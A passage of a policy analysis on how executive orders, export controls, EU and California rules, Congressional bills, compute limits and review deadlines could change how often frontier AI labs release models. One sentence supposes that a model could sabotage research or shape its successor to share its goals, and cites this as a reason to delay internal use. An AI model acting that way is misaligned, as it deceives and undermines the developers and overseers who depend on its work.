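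The 30 days come before any preview. If a lab used all of them and then ran a 13-day preview, like Google's for Gemini 4 Carbon, it would release its model to the public 43 days after finishing it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether to allow for the review in their release schedules. But the lab can keep developing models throughout, so the interval between its releases need not change.

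The order states that it cannot be used to create a mandatory license. Mondaq still expected labs to feel obliged to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In late June the government allowed some "trusted" US organizations access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

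The government never published the order, and Fox Business could not establish why officials had changed their minds (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

A list of launch dates doesn't show this episode, but customers lost access to the company's best public model for 19 days, and other labs learned that the government could do the same to them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

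In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long reviews take or whether they overlap, so they can't estimate how much the framework affects the interval between releases.

The EU's AI Act does not require labs to get approval before they release a general-purpose model, so they can choose their own launch dates, but they may face penalties afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

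California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a safety report no later than the launch of a new frontier model. This rule targets the problem seen in 2025, when safety documents came out after the models they covered, and it delays a launch only if the report isn't ready. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to matter well beyond the state.

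SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold like this misses more of the models that matter. Governments could avoid the problem by measuring what a model can do, though capability tests are easier to dispute than a count of operations.

### Bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, and none had become law. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

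| Bill | Status | Control over releases | Control over development speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Labs need approval before release | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a bill from July | Government can block dangerous models | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests models first and can block them | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

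All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Under the MONITOR Act, independent organizations would check the models. If several organizations worked at once, their reviews could overlap and the interval between releases might not change. But if labs had to wait for a single office to approve the results, that office could become the bottleneck.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside labs to test each model before staff or customers use it. Labs would therefore have to wait before using their newest models to help with their work, which could slow development. The act would also let officials set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as computing power. Such a limit would slow development but would not set the interval between releases.

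The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At its recent rate, Anthropic would launch about 21 more models in that time. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The sponsors say they intend these orders for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

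Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order labs to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). These emergency powers would interrupt particular models but would not set a routine interval between releases.

### Keeping a new model out of research

Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. The lab could sell the model during the wait, so the rule would delay only its successor.

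Suppose a lab needs 45 days to build its next model with the newest model's help, and that research goes twice as fast with the newest model as with an older one. During a 14-day wait, staff using an older model do work that would take seven days with the newest. They then need another 38 days with the newest model, so the interval is 52 days. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming all older models are equally useful.

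| Research speed with the newest model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 48 days | 56 days | 56 days |
| Twice as fast | 52 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| Five times as fast | 56 days | 93 days | 117 days |

If the newest model contributes only a little to research, a 90-day wait lengthens the interval by only 11 days, because staff finish the next model without it. The same rule has a much larger effect once AI does most of the research. This suits Amodei's aim of stopping AI from improving itself faster and faster.

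Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it inadequate and considers a case in which the most dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540 days. These limits assume that all research stops during the waits. The actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models, and Gould and Bostock estimate it at 126 days for a 60-day wait. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

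*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) tentatively proposes a much stricter rule, under which labs could not use a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. At Anthropic's recent pace, its researchers would be using an Opus model four or five versions behind. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

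*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei also proposes a risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Labs would also have to stop at certain levels of capability until their safety and security had caught up. These rules could slow development much more than a fixed wait, because a lab that failed a test would not know when it could continue.

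### Limits on computing power

Governments can also slow development by limiting the computing power that labs use for it. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring each lab to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. If labs now use half their computing power to make models more capable, as Gan assumes, they would have to cut that share by 90%.

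Labs might relabel capability research as safety work. To discourage this, Lifland and colleagues would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so that rivals could use anything valuable. Auditors would then have to check how much computing each activity used, but wouldn't have to decide which research counted as safety.

Existing US limits on chips apply mainly to foreign labs. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's summary that month.

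The rule could lengthen the interval at Moonshot, the lab behind Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access. That implies a current gap of about six months.

This is a rare estimate of how an input limit would change a lab's release interval. But it is a forecast for a complete loss of access, and the rule allows licenses. Even if the time between its major models doubled, Moonshot might still release smaller updates every few months.

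### Queues and deadlines

Reviewing every model could overwhelm the reviewers. Segreto counted one major release every eight days across seven labs in the first half of 2026. If each had needed a 60-day review, the government would have needed at least eight review teams (60/8 = 7.5). They would still have fallen behind when several models arrived together, as happened in September.

The government could hire more teams or review only the models that advance the frontier. It could also give the reviewers a deadline. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications by a set date. The usual targets became ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one.

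The act led the FDA to make many more of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared what happened to new drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with what happened to those approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
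| New "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is large. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, so the confidence interval is very wide and the true effect could be small.

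The deadline may not have caused the problems, because difficult drugs take longer to review and more of them may reach the final weeks before the deadline. This explanation is less convincing because the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been among the most difficult.

FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the same journal. But in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs that deadlines had cut short the late stages of discussion.

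A review deadline can make some decisions worse and still do more good than harm. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster review under the act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life lost.

That balance could be different for AI. A drug with an undiscovered fault mostly harms the people who take it, while a model with dangerous hacking ability can harm people who never use it. The study is still a reason to be careful about the 30-day limit in the June order, which gives the government's testers half the time one tester needed to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

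An AI law could set a target date for finishing a review but let testers take longer if they find a serious problem they can't yet explain. It could also forbid release until the testers reach a decision, so that a missed deadline would not count as approval. Labs would then be less certain of their launch dates, and officials could use extensions to punish a company they disliked. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and giving labs a quick appeal would reduce that risk.

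### Established labs

The cost of a review would burden small companies most. If each review cost $10 million, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on one, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 10%. In Borkovsky's model of product releases, a higher release cost also made the leading company's position safer in some cases.

Legislators can exempt small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied its heavier duties only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would mostly delay the leading developer, which would help smaller rivals catch up.

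Established labs may also want weak rules. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model and could prevent stronger regulation later.

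The draft makes it harder to believe that Anthropic mainly wants to burden newcomers with regulation. It also suggests that legislators should not let the largest labs decide how strict the rules are, whether those labs want stricter or looser ones.

### Foreign rivals

A US law would not bind Chinese labs that train and sell their models outside the US. If US labs had to stop work during each review, as in the last row of the opening table, open developers that kept their own pace could close the eight-point gap of early 2026 in a year.

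Amodei's wait would reduce the lead by less. If the wait is 60 days and the new model doubles research speed, the interval would rise from 45 days to 75 and development would slow to 8.4 points a year. The open developers would then need about 17 months to catch up.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a US slowdown would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is weaker for labs that make most of their own discoveries. Chip controls could preserve more of the US lead, and Amodei wants to tighten them.

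A lead that lasts a year or two may be enough for the short waits Amodei proposes, but not for the much longer slowdown Lifland wants to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### Checking what labs do

To enforce Amodei's wait, officials would need to see how a lab's staff use a new model internally. They would also have to classify that work, since a model that improves the lab's general software may speed up the training of its successor.

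In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, lab employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require a slowdown immediately, with almost no preparation. Both claims can be true because compliance with some rules is easier to check than with others. Auditors could fairly easily check whether labs were following an order to use every chip to serve customers, but enforcing a limit on how fast capabilities may grow would require reliably measuring models that labs keep private.

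As a first step, Congress could let federal evaluators ask labs how much of their development AI performs, including work that no person reviews. The SAFE AI Act would do this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. These evaluators would have more power than METR does now, because the government could act on what they found. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits, because voluntary ones reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

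### Obeying a law is not a conspiracy

Labs would face much less antitrust risk if a law required them to wait than if they agreed among themselves to do so. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent limits amounted to illegal price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the city had set the limits by itself while the landlords only obeyed them.

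A law that made every lab wait 60 days would work the same way. The labs would all delay their models by the same length of time, but each would do so because of the law. Subscribers could not claim damages for a delay that Congress had required.

To avoid conflict with federal antitrust law, a state legislature that requires a waiting period has to set the terms itself or supervise whoever does. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a state law made wine merchants charge prices that the producers had chosen. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated the Sherman Act, partly because California did not review the prices. A state law that told labs to choose a waiting period together, without the state reviewing their choice, could conflict with the Act for the same reason. Congress has more freedom because it can change the Sherman Act.

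The June executive order gives labs less protection because the review is voluntary. Each lab can decide on its own to give the government 30 days with a model. If several labs agreed to use the full 30 days, that would be a private agreement, and so would an agreement among labs to extend a mandatory 60-day wait to 90 days.
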